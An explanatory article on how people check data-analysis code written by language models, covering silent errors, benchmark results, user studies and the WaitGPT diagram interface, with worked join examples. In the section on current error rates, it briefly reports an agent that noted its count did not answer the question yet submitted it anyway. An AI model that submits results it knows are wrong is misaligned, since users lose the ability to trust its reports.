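# Visual Interfaces for Checking Data-Analysis Code Written by Language Models

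## Why is data-analysis code written by a language model hard to check?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs, and people now use them widely to answer questions about data. Someone uploads a spreadsheet or connects a database and types a question in ordinary English. The model writes and runs a program, then returns a number, a table or a chart. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber's internal query tool of this kind handles more than 1.2 million requests a month, and that thousands of OpenAI employees use a similar one on 70,000 datasets.

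Data-analysis code written by a language model can run without an error message and still give a wrong answer, so someone has to judge whether the analysis is correct, which researchers call verification. Visual interfaces for verification supplement or replace the raw code with something easier to look at, such as a diagram of the steps, the data after each step, an editable plan, or a chart of test results. Whether these interfaces reduce errors or mostly make people faster and more confident depends a good deal on what makes the code hard to check.

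### From question to answer

The best-known assistant of this kind is ChatGPT's data analysis mode, formerly Code Interpreter. The user uploads a file and asks a question about it. The model drafts a plan that splits the task into parts, then writes code for the first part, usually in Python with Pandas, a library for handling tables. A separate program runs the code in a closed environment and returns the output to the model. The model rewrites the code if it gets an error message; otherwise it goes on to the next part or writes an answer in prose, often with a chart. A model that repeats this loop for several steps is called a data-analysis agent.

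A program holds a table in memory as a dataframe and changes it through steps called data operations. A filter keeps some rows and drops the rest. A join matches the rows of two tables on a shared column, such as a customer number. A grouping gathers the rows that share a value so that the program can add up or average each group, and a sort puts rows in order. A typical analysis is a chain of these operations. The intermediate state is the data as it stands between two operations, including its contents and its number of rows and columns. A person who works in a spreadsheet sees every intermediate state because she produces each one by hand, but a person who asks an assistant sees only the table she uploaded and the final answer.

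The loop deals well with mistakes that make the code crash. When the code misspells a column name, Python stops with an error message, the model reads the message, and the next version is usually fixed before the user knows anything went wrong. The mistakes that remain are mostly in code that runs. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls a mistake a silent error when the code runs to the end and returns a plausible but incorrect result, with no sign of failure.

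In ordinary programming, people catch many silent errors with tests, which compare the code's output with the expected result. Such tests are harder for an analyst to write because she doesn't know the answer in advance, and she rarely wants to keep the code. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) points out that analysis is more exploratory than other programming and that the insight matters more than the finished code, so people need to check quickly and often.

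### The November returns

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes a small invented example. Three analysts, Jane, Kate and Alex, work for a company that sells through an online marketplace. They want to know how many distinct products bought in November were returned, because returns may point to quality problems. Their table has one row per order, with the order date, product code, quantity, and a status of either "Delivered to Buyer" or "Returned to Seller".

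Jane, Kate and Alex each try to answer the same question about a data file: "How many items purchased within the month of November were returned to seller?" Jane filters the rows in a spreadsheet and finds two products. Kate writes the same filters in Python, looks at the data after each step, and also gets two. Alex uploads the file to an assistant and types in the question. The assistant writes code, runs it, explains its steps and answers 5. Alex reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the number. He learns that it is wrong only when he compares answers with the other two.

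The code selects the November orders, then the returned ones among them, which should leave the same two rows that Jane saw. It then adds up the quantity column and gets five units, but the analysts wanted a count of distinct product codes. In Pandas, the code for the sum and the code for the count differ by a few characters. The word "items" in Alex's question could mean either units or distinct products, so the code correctly answers a question he might have been asking.

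The explanation helped him so little because the same model wrote both it and the code, from the same reading of the question. A sentence about five returned items would match his wording exactly. To catch the mistake, he needed either to see the two rows or to know clearly what the last step should have been. Gu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that such errors will probably persist whatever the underlying model, because natural language can be misread. Later results are relevant to this prediction.

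### What goes wrong

An early list of mistakes comes from Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *WaitGPT*, a prototype that draws a model's code as a diagram while the model writes it. Before building it they interviewed eight ChatGPT users, who had met five kinds of problem:

| Issue | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Incomplete workflow | Leaves out a needed step, such as excluding empty values before taking a mean |
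| Non-existing symbols | Calls a function, sets a parameter or uses a variable that has no definition |
| Data transform failure | Mishandles an unusual value, for example by reading an attribute that some records lack |
| Wrong columns | Picks the wrong column or columns |
| Unreasonable values | Sets a parameter badly, such as too high a threshold for outliers |

An undefined name stops a Python program at once, and a missing attribute usually does too. The other three errors let the program finish. The list doesn't include frequencies, and because it records what users had noticed, it probably overrepresents crashes, which are much harder to miss than a wrong column.

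That list also dates from 2024. Two years later, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) reported on *MUSE*, an interface for supervising long agent runs. They found that syntax errors and crashes were rare, even with Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker of their two models, but users got results that looked complete and contained many silent errors. An automatic monitor flagged suspicious steps as the agents worked. Of its warnings, 56% concerned unverified schema assumptions, where the agent had assumed, without checking, how the table was organised or what its columns held. Another 16% concerned missing data that the agent had not inspected. A further 12% concerned single-split evaluation, where the agent had tested a predictive model on only one split of the data into training and test sets, so a lucky split could inflate the score.

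These figures count warnings, and a flagged step may be correct. The monitor also used rules that the researchers had set beforehand, so it would miss other kinds of mistakes. The tasks were prediction problems from the data-science site Kaggle, which explains why model evaluation is among the top three. A person who asks for an average will never run into a single-split problem. Haiku drew 27% more warnings than the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, a smaller gap than one might hope for.

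Other studies from 2026 also found that few failures were crashes. For *CODA-BENCH* (2026), a test of coding agents on data-heavy tasks, researchers sorted 200 failures by hand. Of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 6.5% were execution errors, 44.0% came from incorrect analysis logic, and 33.0% came from a failure to find the right files. Execution errors were a larger share (12.6%) for Kimi-K2.6, an open model. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on reusing neuroscience recordings, found that failures were rarely simple execution errors. The agents made assumptions about what the data contained, often based on an ambiguous variable name, and did not check them against the raw data or the documentation.

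In practice, the errors are often mundane. In one case from Yan and colleagues, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows matched, so the program paired every row in one ranking with every row in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another, an inner join, which keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables, dropped an entire year without warning. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) describes population tables that hold rows for men, for women and for the total, so a model that adds up the column without a filter counts everybody twice. Ma and colleagues found agents that labelled women as men because they searched medical records for the text "MALE", which also appears in "FEMALE".

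A subtler case comes from *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by the data-software vendor TextQL that simulates a food-delivery company. One task depends on which customers counted as members when a discount offer went out. A member whose card is declined loses the benefits after seven days, but the contract does not end until somebody cancels it weeks later. Twenty-four of the failing runs determined membership from the contract dates, and seven of those had every other figure right to within a few dollars. A reviewer would have found sound code, sensible column names and numbers of the expected size. The three passing runs used the billing history and compared the result with the orders on which a benefit was actually applied. One of them, by GPT-6.1 Sol, had also begun from the contract dates, but started over after finding 1,057 supposed members' orders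 without any benefit.

Studies disagree about where in an analysis the errors cluster. Ma and colleagues attribute 57% of wrong answers to faulty implementation, 31% to a plan that could not have worked, and 11% to the wrong choice of data. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), computation accounts for 8 to 12% of wrong values, and most come from the wrong slice of the data or from outside evidence. The studies probably disagree in part because they define errors differently. For Ma and colleagues, a data-selection error means querying the wrong source, such as the wrong column, so a filter that keeps the wrong rows of the right table could count as an implementation error in their study and as a wrong slice in the other. If the slice is wrong, every later calculation can still be correct, and a user who reviews the arithmetic will not find the error. *Same Context, Different Agents*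 also found that GPT-5.5 answered without using any tool in 53% of its runs in the plain configuration, which leaves the user no code to check.

### How often current models are wrong

*SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to the situation of a person with one table and one question. It uses public tables of 1,000 rows, each with a planted pattern, such as a batch of corrupted values with a column that marks them, or an effect that rises with some variable and then falls. Planting the patterns made the right answers known and kept models from relying on what they remembered of a famous dataset. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI each answered 140 questions with a Python tool. Together they got 64.6% right. Individual scores ranged from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Fable 5 at 67.1%.

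About a third of the answers were not fully right (the score counts partly correct answers as failures). The models scored 83.8% on questions about what was wrong with a table and 41.9% on questions about how one variable affects another. The questions in this test involve searching for hidden patterns and are harder than most everyday questions, so these figures are not the error rate for a simple count or average.

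SleuthBench also tests the 2024 prediction about language by asking every question in two wordings, one that names the statistical task in technical terms and one that describes a business concern. Accuracy fell from 67.1% to 62.1% with the business wording, and from 51.0% to 32.8% on the harder family of questions. People who most need an assistant tend to use the business wording. Misreadings like the one that caught Alex still happen two years later, although these results don't show how much a model could narrow the gap by asking what the user meant.

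Scores drop further when the data are spread across many tables or databases. On the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, where every question spans several databases and 73% also require the agent to reconcile mismatched identifiers, the best agent (GPT-5.5) was right on 57% of first attempts. On Argo-Bench, which has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows, the best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks. Accuracy also falls over long conversations. In Xu, Lu and colleagues' *LongDS-Bench* (2026), where a task averages 33 linked requests, it fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. A user who finds the first few answers right and then checks less carefully is therefore likely to miss errors.

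Failures are hard for a person to catch when they look like successes, and many do. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs, across three benchmarks, in which the agent DS-STAR scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a wrong result that looked normal, even though it had a step for verifying its own work. These silent errors made up 41.8% of everything it delivered. DS-STAR ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model would presumably deliver fewer. But the most capable models show the same pattern. On Argo-Bench's dashboard tasks, 66.9% of the submissions that had the right structure scored zero on their values.

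The models' own expressions of doubt do not help much either. When Tomitsuka and colleagues asked for forecasts with a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time, the range contained it 44.8% of the time. In another task, GPT-6 Astra noted in its log that its count did not establish the number the prompt had asked for but submitted the count anyway, which a careful reader of the log would have caught.

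### Checking with text, code and tables

Seven of the eight people Xie and colleagues interviewed hardly ever opened the code while ChatGPT was writing it. Instead, they turned to personal matters or reread earlier parts of the conversation. ChatGPT collapsed the code by default and showed its progress only as a percentage. The interviewees were six postgraduates, an undergraduate and a data journalist, all of whom had used ChatGPT's data analysis mode at least five times. They walked the researchers through past sessions, and five of them repeated one while thinking aloud. An exploratory task took from half a minute to three minutes, and a small mistake near the start could carry through every later step before anyone looked.

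After the code ran, all eight participants read the written answer and looked at any charts. Six also inspected the script, especially when the result was important. Seven found the code hard to verify despite the model's comments, partly because it used advanced syntax or packages they did not know. One participant had started asking the model to write like a freshman. Another said they could not tell what a function's parameter was for, "let alone correct it". The journalist used a simpler check, asking the model for a figure he already knew, such as a mean, to see whether it matched. Three participants sometimes regenerated the whole response instead of sending a correction, which gave them new code to check from the beginning.

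Kazemitabaar and colleagues saw related habits among only 15 people, mostly students, who regularly analysed data in Python. The participants used ChatGPT with a plug-in that ran its code in a notebook, and sent 301 prompts in total. They used 106 prompts to change what the model did and another 76 to look at the data. Thirty-six prompts corrected an assumption the model had made. The chat did not list these assumptions, so participants found them by looking for them or by noticing an odd result.

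Gu and colleagues studied in more detail how people check such analyses. They recruited 22 people with data-analysis experience at a large software company, including programme managers, software engineers and a finance manager. Thirteen described themselves as at most somewhat comfortable with programming. The researchers took questions that data scientists had written about real datasets, ran them through Code Interpreter, and kept ten of the analyses, eight with errors and two without. The November question was one of the eight. The researchers told participants that an intern had put each question to an AI and was not sure about the answer, then asked them to decide whether the analysis was right.

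The researchers built an interface for the study that offered more than ChatGPT did. The left side showed the usual chat, with the explanation, the code and its comments. On the right, participants could open, sort and filter the original table, the intermediate tables and the result, and see a summary chart of every column. They could not send follow-up prompts. This kept prompting skill from affecting the comparison, but it also meant participants could not ask about their doubts as people normally do.

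Participants produced 52 verification workflows, each running from the start of checking an analysis to a verdict. They showed two kinds of behaviour. In procedure-oriented behaviour, a person asks "what did the AI do?" and follows the explanation and the code, using the tables as support. In data-oriented behaviour, the person asks "does the data make sense?" and studies the tables, using the code as support. Participants began with procedure-oriented behaviour in 41 of the 52 workflows, and data-oriented behaviour appeared in 25.

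Participants tended to switch from following the procedure to examining the data when they suspected a problem. On 31 occasions, a participant had noticed a possible problem but not yet resolved it. On 17 of these, the participant turned to the data next, and in 13 of the 17 they had been following the procedure until then. One participant, reading the steps of an analysis of the top-rated Nivea products, realised that it had left out a brand named "Nivea Men". They settled the doubt by opening the original table, filtering it for Nivea and spot-checking products. This pattern also suggests a weakness, since a person who reads the steps and finds nothing odd has less reason to open the tables.

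Participants caught quite a few errors more through general knowledge than by reading the code or tables. One saw that "Jurassic World is not a Bollywood movie". Another thought 2,800 flights in a day was a lot for one city and went back to the procedure. A third asked whether a column of percentages added up to 100. Such checks are quick, but they work only when the wrong answer looks strange, and a count of two returned products looks as plausible as a count of five.

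How participants checked the code depended on their background. A software engineer asked to just look at the code, while a participant from finance compared all the tables and formed an expectation of what each should contain. Some people who knew no Python managed by translating the steps into SQL, the standard database language, and comparing those with the comments. Others lost confidence when they could not follow the code. One of them went back to the original table, unable to tell whether the intermediate tables had been sliced correctly. To judge an intermediate table, participants had to know which line of code had made it, and they went back and forth between the two panels to work that out.

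The study aimed to describe behaviour, not to measure a detection rate, but its counts give a rough lower bound on how many flawed analyses went unnoticed. In 18 workflows the researchers recorded no moment at which the participant noticed an issue, and only 13 workflows had a correct analysis. Participants therefore noticed no possible problem in at least five of the 39 flawed analyses. The participants had been told about an unsure intern, had practised on a tutorial task with a deliberate mistake in it, and had nothing else to do for forty minutes. An analyst with a deadline and a fluent answer from the model is likely to do worse.

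Some participants looked closely and still overrelied on the model, meaning they accepted a wrong output as correct. One was sceptical of a result about flight numbers, compared the explanation and code with the data, and decided the result looked "more or less correct". Another, who had the November question, went through the original orders by hand and used the model's explanation and code to work out what the output should be. The result table matched, so this participant concluded that the assistant was right.

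## How does WaitGPT turn generated code into a node-link diagram?

Participants in Gu and colleagues' study had to work out for themselves which line of code had made which table. WaitGPT, a prototype by Xie and colleagues, shows them that connection. The user types requests as she would to any chat assistant, but while the model writes its code, she sees a node-link diagram instead of the code. Boxes stand for tables, operations or results, lines show how they connect, and the diagram grows as the code comes in. Xie and colleagues explain on their project page that they wanted to make users more proactive. A user who notices something odd can step in before the mistake affects the rest of the analysis.

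An ordinary program, not the language model, reads the code, runs it and draws the diagram. Unlike the written explanation that misled Alex, the diagram comes from the code alone. If the code adds up quantities, the diagram shows a sum, whatever the user meant by "items". But the boxes use the model's variable names, so a table the model named `returned_items` appears under that name whatever it holds.

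### A small example

In the paper's scenario, a college lecturer named Zoey uploads one spreadsheet of student profiles and another of assignment scores, and asks how students from different backgrounds compare. The version below uses invented data and is small enough to check by hand. Its diagram follows from the rules Xie and colleagues published, not from a run of the prototype.

The first file, `students.csv`, has four rows:

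| id | student_id | background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S11 | Arts |
| 2 | S12 | Arts |
| 3 | S13 | Science |
| 4 | S14 | Science |

The second, `scores.csv`, has eight, because each student handed in two assignments:

| id | student_id | score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S13 | 78 |
| 2 | S14 | 84 |
| 3 | S11 | 61 |
| 4 | S12 | 70 |
| 5 | S12 | 66 |
| 6 | S13 | 88 |
| 7 | S11 | 59 |
| 8 | S14 | 90 |

Suppose the model writes this script (after the usual lines that import the libraries):

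```python
students = pd.read_csv("students.csv")
scores = pd.read_csv("scores.csv")
merged = students.merge(scores, on="id")
means = merged[["background", "score"]].groupby("background", as_index=False).mean()
sns.barplot(data=means, x="background", y="score")
```

The first two lines load the files. The third joins the two tables, the fourth averages the scores for each background, and the fifth draws a bar chart. The mistake is in the third line, which matches rows on `id`, a row number in both files, instead of `student_id`, which identifies the student. The script therefore pairs the first student with the first score, which belongs to somebody else. It runs without an error and produces an average of 81 for Arts and 65.5 for Science. The true averages are 64 and 85, so the lecturer would conclude that the wrong group needs help.

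### Reading the code

To run code, the model sends it to a Python tool. WaitGPT checks whether the code is a data analysis and, if so, passes it to a parser. The parser builds an abstract syntax tree, which breaks the code into its grammatical parts without running it. For the third line of the script, the top of the tree is an assignment, with the name `merged` on one side and a call on the other. The call splits into the method `merge`, the variable `students` that the method belongs to, the argument `scores`, and a parameter `on` with the value `"id"`.

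A set of hand-written rules then turns these parts into pieces of a diagram. The method name `merge` makes this a Merge operation. The variables `students` and `scores` are its inputs, `on = id` is a setting to display, and `merged` is a new table. The rules rely on the way people normally call functions in three libraries: Pandas, and the charting libraries Matplotlib and Seaborn. Xie and colleagues chose these because ChatGPT used them by default. The rules recognise eleven operations:

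- Load Data and Inspect, which read in a table and look at it
- Select and Filter, which keep some of the columns or some of the rows
- Sort, Group and Merge
- Transform and Add Column, which change values or create new ones
- Aggregate, which reduces many values to one, such as a mean
- Visualize, which draws a chart

Code that fits none of these, or that loops, gets a poorer picture or none.

One line of code can contain several operations, because programmers often write Pandas code as a method chain, in which each step acts directly on the output of the one before it. The fourth line of the script is a chain that picks two columns, groups the rows by background and takes the mean. The parser turns it into three operations (Select, Group and Aggregate).

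The tree also doesn't show whether a name such as `students` refers to a table, a list or a number. This can matter because different kinds of object share method names. Python lists have a `sort` method, for example, and sorting a list of labels is not a step in the analysis that a user needs to see. WaitGPT therefore keeps a record of every variable that holds a table. It can do this because a table comes only from an outside source, such as a file, or from an earlier operation on another table. After the first two lines of the script, the record contains `students` and `scores`. When the parser reaches the third line, it can attach the Merge to both of them and add `merged` to the record.

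The result is a graph with three types of node. A table node stands for a variable that holds a table. An operation node stands for one data operation and lists its settings. A result node stands for something the user can look at, such as a printed value or a chart. Four relations link them:

| Relation | Runs from | Runs to | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Table | Operation | `students` to Merge |
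| Assignment | Operation | New table | Merge to `merged` |
| Operation chain | Operation | Next operation | Select to Group |
| Result generation | Operation | Result | Visualize to the bar chart |

An operation chain link appears where the code doesn't name the intermediate table. For example, the script doesn't name the table of two selected columns before grouping it, so there is no table node between Select and Group. An operation that changes a table in place or outputs nothing has no assignment link.

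The diagram for the whole example has twelve nodes (four tables, seven operations and one result). It takes up more room than the five lines of code, but diagrams save space for longer scripts. The longest script in the evaluation by Xie and colleagues had 47 lines and 1,836 characters, and its diagram had 16 nodes.

### Running the code as it arrives

The tree for the third line contains `on="id"` but not the result of the join, which WaitGPT can get only by running the code. Similar assistants waited until the model had finished the whole script. WaitGPT breaks the script into blocks and runs each one as soon as it is ready, in a closed environment (a sandbox) that also holds the user's files. Each block must contain at least one complete statement, because a parser can't process a partial one. The third line of the example can therefore run while the model is still writing the fourth,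 and the user can see the joined table before any average is computed.

WaitGPT makes two changes to the code before it runs. It first splits method chains into separate statements, so that every step leaves behind a table with a name. It then inserts print statements after the operations, using templates. The fourth line of the script would turn into something like this:

```python
step_1 = merged[["background", "score"]]
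print(step_1.shape, list(step_1.columns))
step_2 = step_1.groupby("background", as_index=False)
means = step_2.mean()
print(means.shape, list(means.columns))
```

The inserted lines record the table's number of rows and columns and its column names, and WaitGPT attaches this information to the operation that produced the table. Splitting the chain doesn't change the answer, since each method still receives the same table. It gives WaitGPT access to the table that goes into the grouping, which the original line never stores.

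Some earlier tools for explaining Pandas code put the logging inside the library. Xie and colleagues considered this approach but chose to add lines to the model's script instead, so the system depends less on a particular version of the library.

WaitGPT also saves a copy of the program's memory for each piece of code the model sends. If the user later changes the join, WaitGPT can restore the saved variables and rerun the code from there. Without the copy, a change in the middle of a long conversation could force the user to repeat everything before it.

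### Drawing the diagram

Table nodes are yellow, operation nodes pink and result nodes white. A table node shows only the variable's name, and a result node shows a thumbnail. Operation nodes contain the most information, so the type of operation is in bold and the names of settings are in a different style from their values. In the example, the third line produces a pink node labeled as a merge, with `id` beneath it as the column to match on.

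A chain of operations runs from top to bottom. If the code uses one table for several purposes, each purpose gets its own chain, and the chains appear side by side in the order the code ran. A follow-up question usually leads to new code that uses an old table. For example, if the lecturer next asked about only the second assignment, the new code might start from `merged`. The new diagram would then begin with a copy of the `merged` node, and a curved line would connect it to the original earlier in the conversation.

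The diagram represents a table at a given point with a table glyph, which is a small grid. The grid has as many columns as the table, and its number of rows is proportional to the table's. In the example, the `students` grid is three columns wide, and the `scores` grid is equally wide but twice as tall. The grid for the merged table is five columns wide and as tall as the `students` grid. The glyph gives a rough idea of size, and the user clicks on the operation node for exact figures. Xie and colleagues note that the design stops working for tables with more than about 20 columns.

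WaitGPT animates the glyphs in the diagram. When the parser finds an operation, a layout program adds a greyed-out node. Once the code has run and the row counts are available, the node becomes active, and the grid slides along the line from the previous node. WaitGPT queues these animations and plays them in order, so the user can follow each one even if several lines finish at nearly the same moment.

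The next table shows the shape of the data after each step of the example. The third column is for the script as the model wrote it, and the last column is for the repaired script.

| Step | Nodes and links | Rows × columns, joined on `id` | Rows × columns, joined on `student_id` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load Data → `students` | 4 × 3 | 4 × 3 |
| 2 | Load Data → `scores` | 8 × 3 | 8 × 3 |
| 3 | `students` and `scores` → Merge → `merged` | 4 × 5 | 8 × 5 |
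| 4 | `merged` → Select | 4 × 2 | 8 × 2 |
| 5 | Select → Group | 4 × 2, in two groups | 8 × 2, in two groups |
| 6 | Group → Aggregate → `means` | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 |
| 7 | `means` → Visualize → bar chart | no table | no table |

### Finding and repairing the join

In both versions, the final table has one row for Arts and one for Science, so a user can't see the error from its shape. The difference appears at step 3, where eight scores go into the Merge and only four rows come out. Each score belongs to one student, so a correct join should keep all eight. In the paper's scenario, Zoey also spots her mistake from a drop in the number of rows.

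According to the Pandas documentation, a merge is an inner join by default. Row numbers 5 to 8 exist only in the scores file, so the merge drops those scores. The four that remain are attached to the wrong students. Pandas's optional `validate` setting raises an error when a join column that should have unique values contains repeats, but it would not have helped because row numbers never repeat.

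The row count is a useful clue only for some kinds of join. If the model had written a right join, which keeps every row of the second table, `merged` would have had eight rows, four of them missing the background. The averages would still have been 81 and 65.5, since Pandas ignores rows with a missing group by default. The user would have had to look inside the table to notice the missing values.

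To do that, the user clicks on the `merged` node, which opens a panel showing the rows. Pandas adds a suffix when two tables share a column name that isn't part of the join, so the panel has columns called `student_id_x` and `student_id_y`. The first row has S11 in one and S13 in the other. The two IDs differ in all four rows, so the merge has combined records from different students.

The user can then find the line of code responsible by opening the code panel, which is closed by default, and hovering over the Merge node. WaitGPT highlights the matching line.

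She can also make the repair without editing the code directly. The settings in an operation node are editable fields, some with drop-down menus. She changes `id` to `student_id`, WaitGPT writes the change into the script, and she presses the re-run button. The sandbox runs the corrected script, and `merged` now has eight rows because each of the four students matches two scores. The averages are 64 for Arts and 85 for Science. The language model receives the new output and continues its analysis, which gives the user a new written answer and a new chart.

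Researchers use "steering" to mean changing what the model does by editing a step, a plan or an instruction. In ChatGPT at the time, the user would have had to describe the mistake in a message and wait for a new script, which might differ from the old one in other places. For small fixes, five of the eight ChatGPT users whom Xie and colleagues interviewed avoided this by copying the code into their own programming software and changing it there, which works only for people who can program. Editing a field in a box is easier, though the user still needs to know that `student_id` is the right column.

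An edit like this can also break later code. The repair combines the two student columns into one, so `merged` no longer has a column called `student_id_x`. No later line uses that name here, but if one did, the re-run would stop with an error.

### Asking about a single step

Some mistakes can't be fixed by changing a setting. Xie and colleagues give an example on their project page, in which a script sorts employees by salary and the order comes out wrong. The Sort node looks fine because it names the right column, but when the user opens the table, they can see that the salaries are stored as text. A computer sorts text one character at a time, so 95000 counts as larger than 120000 because 9 comes after 1.

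The salary column must be converted to numbers before the sort, and the user may not know how to write that conversion. In WaitGPT, she can select a node and type a request in ordinary English. The model then receives the request, the line of code behind the node, and a description of the table that includes its size, column names, data types and up to 1,000 characters of its rows. The data types matter most for the salary problem. In a large table, 1,000 characters cover only a few rows, so an unusual value further down will not reach the model this way.

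WaitGPT puts the model's suggestion into the code panel and keeps the old version as a comment so the user can compare the two. Nothing runs until she presses the re-run button. She can also use the same box just to ask why the code does something.

These side exchanges stay out of the main conversation and the model's memory of it. Xie and colleagues had in mind interviewees who regenerated whole answers, some because they feared that commenting on a small step would disturb the flow of the analysis. The repair reaches the main conversation only as a new result when the code runs again. This keeps the thread short, but if the user explained in a side exchange that salaries are stored as text, the model will not have that explanation when it writes its next script.

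After the model has finished, the user can review the analysis at her own speed by replaying the animation or by scrolling, which makes the diagram grow as she moves down. Journalists call this technique scrollytelling. If the code panel is open, the highlighted lines change along with the diagram. For long conversations, WaitGPT prompts the model to write a short summary of each piece of analysis and arranges the summaries in a small map for navigation. Because the model writes these summaries, they can contain the kind of mistake that misled Alex, so the diagram is safer to check.

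### The model and the released code

WaitGPT ran on `gpt-4-0125-preview`, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Its interface is a web page, and a server parses and runs the code. Xie and colleagues largely followed OpenAI's general guidance when writing the prompts and did little to tune them, so the mistakes users saw were probably similar to those of the plain model.

OpenAI shut down that model on March 26, 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, so nobody can run the original system as it was in the study. OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as a replacement, but it has scheduled the August 2025 release of GPT-5 for removal on December 11, 2026.

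Most of WaitGPT, including the parser, the inserted print statements and the glyphs, can work on Python scripts from any model. But the parser's rules cover three libraries that ChatGPT favoured in 2024, so it would recognise less of the code from a newer model that mostly uses other libraries or joins and groups data in a database.

Xie and colleagues have since published an updated version of the code on GitHub. Its MIT licence lets anyone use and change it, and running it requires the user's own OpenAI account key. According to its documentation, the current version supports data analysis driven by a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The documentation warns people to run the software only on their own computer, because the server sends the account key to the web browser, where a stranger could read it if the site were public. The release is therefore useful to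 researchers who want to build on the prototype, but unsuitable as a product.

The project page has the prompts, screenshots of the study tasks and a video of the salary case. The first author, Liwenhan Xie, has since moved mostly to helping people create charts and animations with AI models, in projects such as *DataWink* and *DataSway* (both 2025). Her doctoral dissertation is about ways to steer those models.

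## Which errors show up in such a diagram, and which stay hidden?

The lecturer's bad join was easy to find because eight scores went into the Merge box and only four rows came out. Many mistakes are harder to see in the diagram, and some don't appear at all. A WaitGPT diagram shows operations, settings, table names and rough sizes, and users can click to see the cell values. It doesn't show what the question requires, such as which rows should count or what the user meant by a word.

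We can infer from the published design where each kind of error would appear. This is not an experimental result, and people can overlook an error that the diagram shows clearly.

### A small shop's orders

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an assistant how much she sold in each region. Her file `orders.csv` has six rows:

| order | customer | status | units | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | Delivered | 2 | 120 |
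| 102 | B | Delivered | 1 | 95 |
| 103 | A | Returned | 4 | 200 |
| 104 | C | Delivered | 1 | 40 |
| 104 | C | Delivered | 1 | 40 |
| 105 | D | Delivered | 3 | 60 |

Order 104 appears twice because of a fault in the export. A second file, `customers.csv`, places customers A and D in the North and B and C in the South. Returned orders don't count as sales, so a correct script looks like this:

```python
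orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
customers = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")
sold = orders[orders["status"] == "Delivered"]
sold = sold.drop_duplicates()
merged = sold.merge(customers, on="customer")
totals = merged.groupby("region", as_index=False)["amount"].sum()
```

The filter leaves five rows, the removal of duplicates leaves four, and the join keeps all four. The North sold 180 and the South 135. Here is what several faults do to the diagram and to the answer:

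| Fault | Trace in the diagram | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 rows enter Merge, 4 leave | 180 | 135 |
| Customer file lacks D | 4 enter Merge, 3 leave | 120 | 135 |
| Customer file lists B twice | 4 enter Merge, 5 leave | 180 | 230 |
| Customer file lacks D and lists B twice | 4 enter Merge, 4 leave | 120 | 230 |
| Sum of the wrong column | Aggregate box names `units` | 5 | 2 |
| No filter | A box is absent | 380 | 135 |
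| No removal of duplicates | A box is absent | 180 | 175 |

### Joins that lose or multiply rows

If the customer file lacks D, the inner join drops order 105, and the South seems to outsell the North. If the file lists B twice, perhaps at an old and a new address, the join pairs order 102 with both entries and counts its 95 twice. Either way, the number of rows changes at the Merge box. To recognise this as a mistake, the owner has to know that every order belongs to exactly one customer, so a join that only looks up a region should not change the number of rows. The same drop would be correct if the customer file listed only loyalty scheme members and she had asked about members.

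When both faults occur, their effects on the row count cancel out. One order disappears, another appears twice, and the Merge box still outputs the expected four rows. Exact cancellation is fairly unlikely, but partial cancellation is enough to make a serious problem look small.

Losses are also hard to see in large tables, since a few missing rows barely change the height of a table glyph. The tutorial *Validating a merge* notes that getting one row instead of two is obvious, but a couple of rows missing from millions are easy to overlook. One participant in Xie and colleagues' evaluation would have preferred a small note of the table's dimensions. The tutorial recommends the Pandas setting `indicator`, which marks each row as matched or as present in only one table. With an outer join, which keeps unmatched rows, it would expose order 105. But it would label both copies of order 102 as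 matched, so catching the repeated customer requires the `validate` setting.

A drop in the row count can also look right when the code has removed rows it should have kept. In *NoteFlow*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built such a case to test their tool, which draws the tables in a Python notebook as a node-link diagram with charts attached. A script cleaned a COVID-19 dataset by dropping every row with a missing value. Several countries had no recovery figures after 2021, so the script removed them from the later years. Dropping incomplete rows is a sensible step that normally shrinks a table, so the reader can't notice the error without knowing, or finding out, which rows were removed.

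### Wrong settings

If the script adds up `units` instead of `amount`, the Aggregate box shows the wrong column name. To catch the error, the owner needs to know what her columns mean, which is easy here. This was much harder in the membership task from Argo-Bench. A diagram would have shown the contract-date column, but a reviewer would still have needed to know that benefits can stop weeks before a contract ends.

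Thresholds work the same way. Suppose the owner asks for total sales from orders of 60 or more, and the script keeps rows where `amount > 60`. The Filter box shows the condition, two rows come out instead of three, and the total is 215 instead of 275. She can catch the mistake if she remembers that an order of exactly 60 should count. The `>` is probably easier to spot in a box than in the middle of a script.

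People often haven't settled such details when they make a request. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified the ambiguities in the written requests of *PrepBench*, a benchmark of 306 data-preparation tasks. Nearly half (48.5%) concerned special cases, such as whether an order of exactly $100 falls under a rule for orders of "$100+". A condition shown in a box of the diagram can therefore raise a question the user had not considered.

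An incomplete setting is harder to notice than a wrong one. If the owner asks for sales by region and month and the Group box lists only `region`, every word in the box is correct. She has to compare the list with her request to see that `month` is missing.

### Wrong values in a table of the right shape

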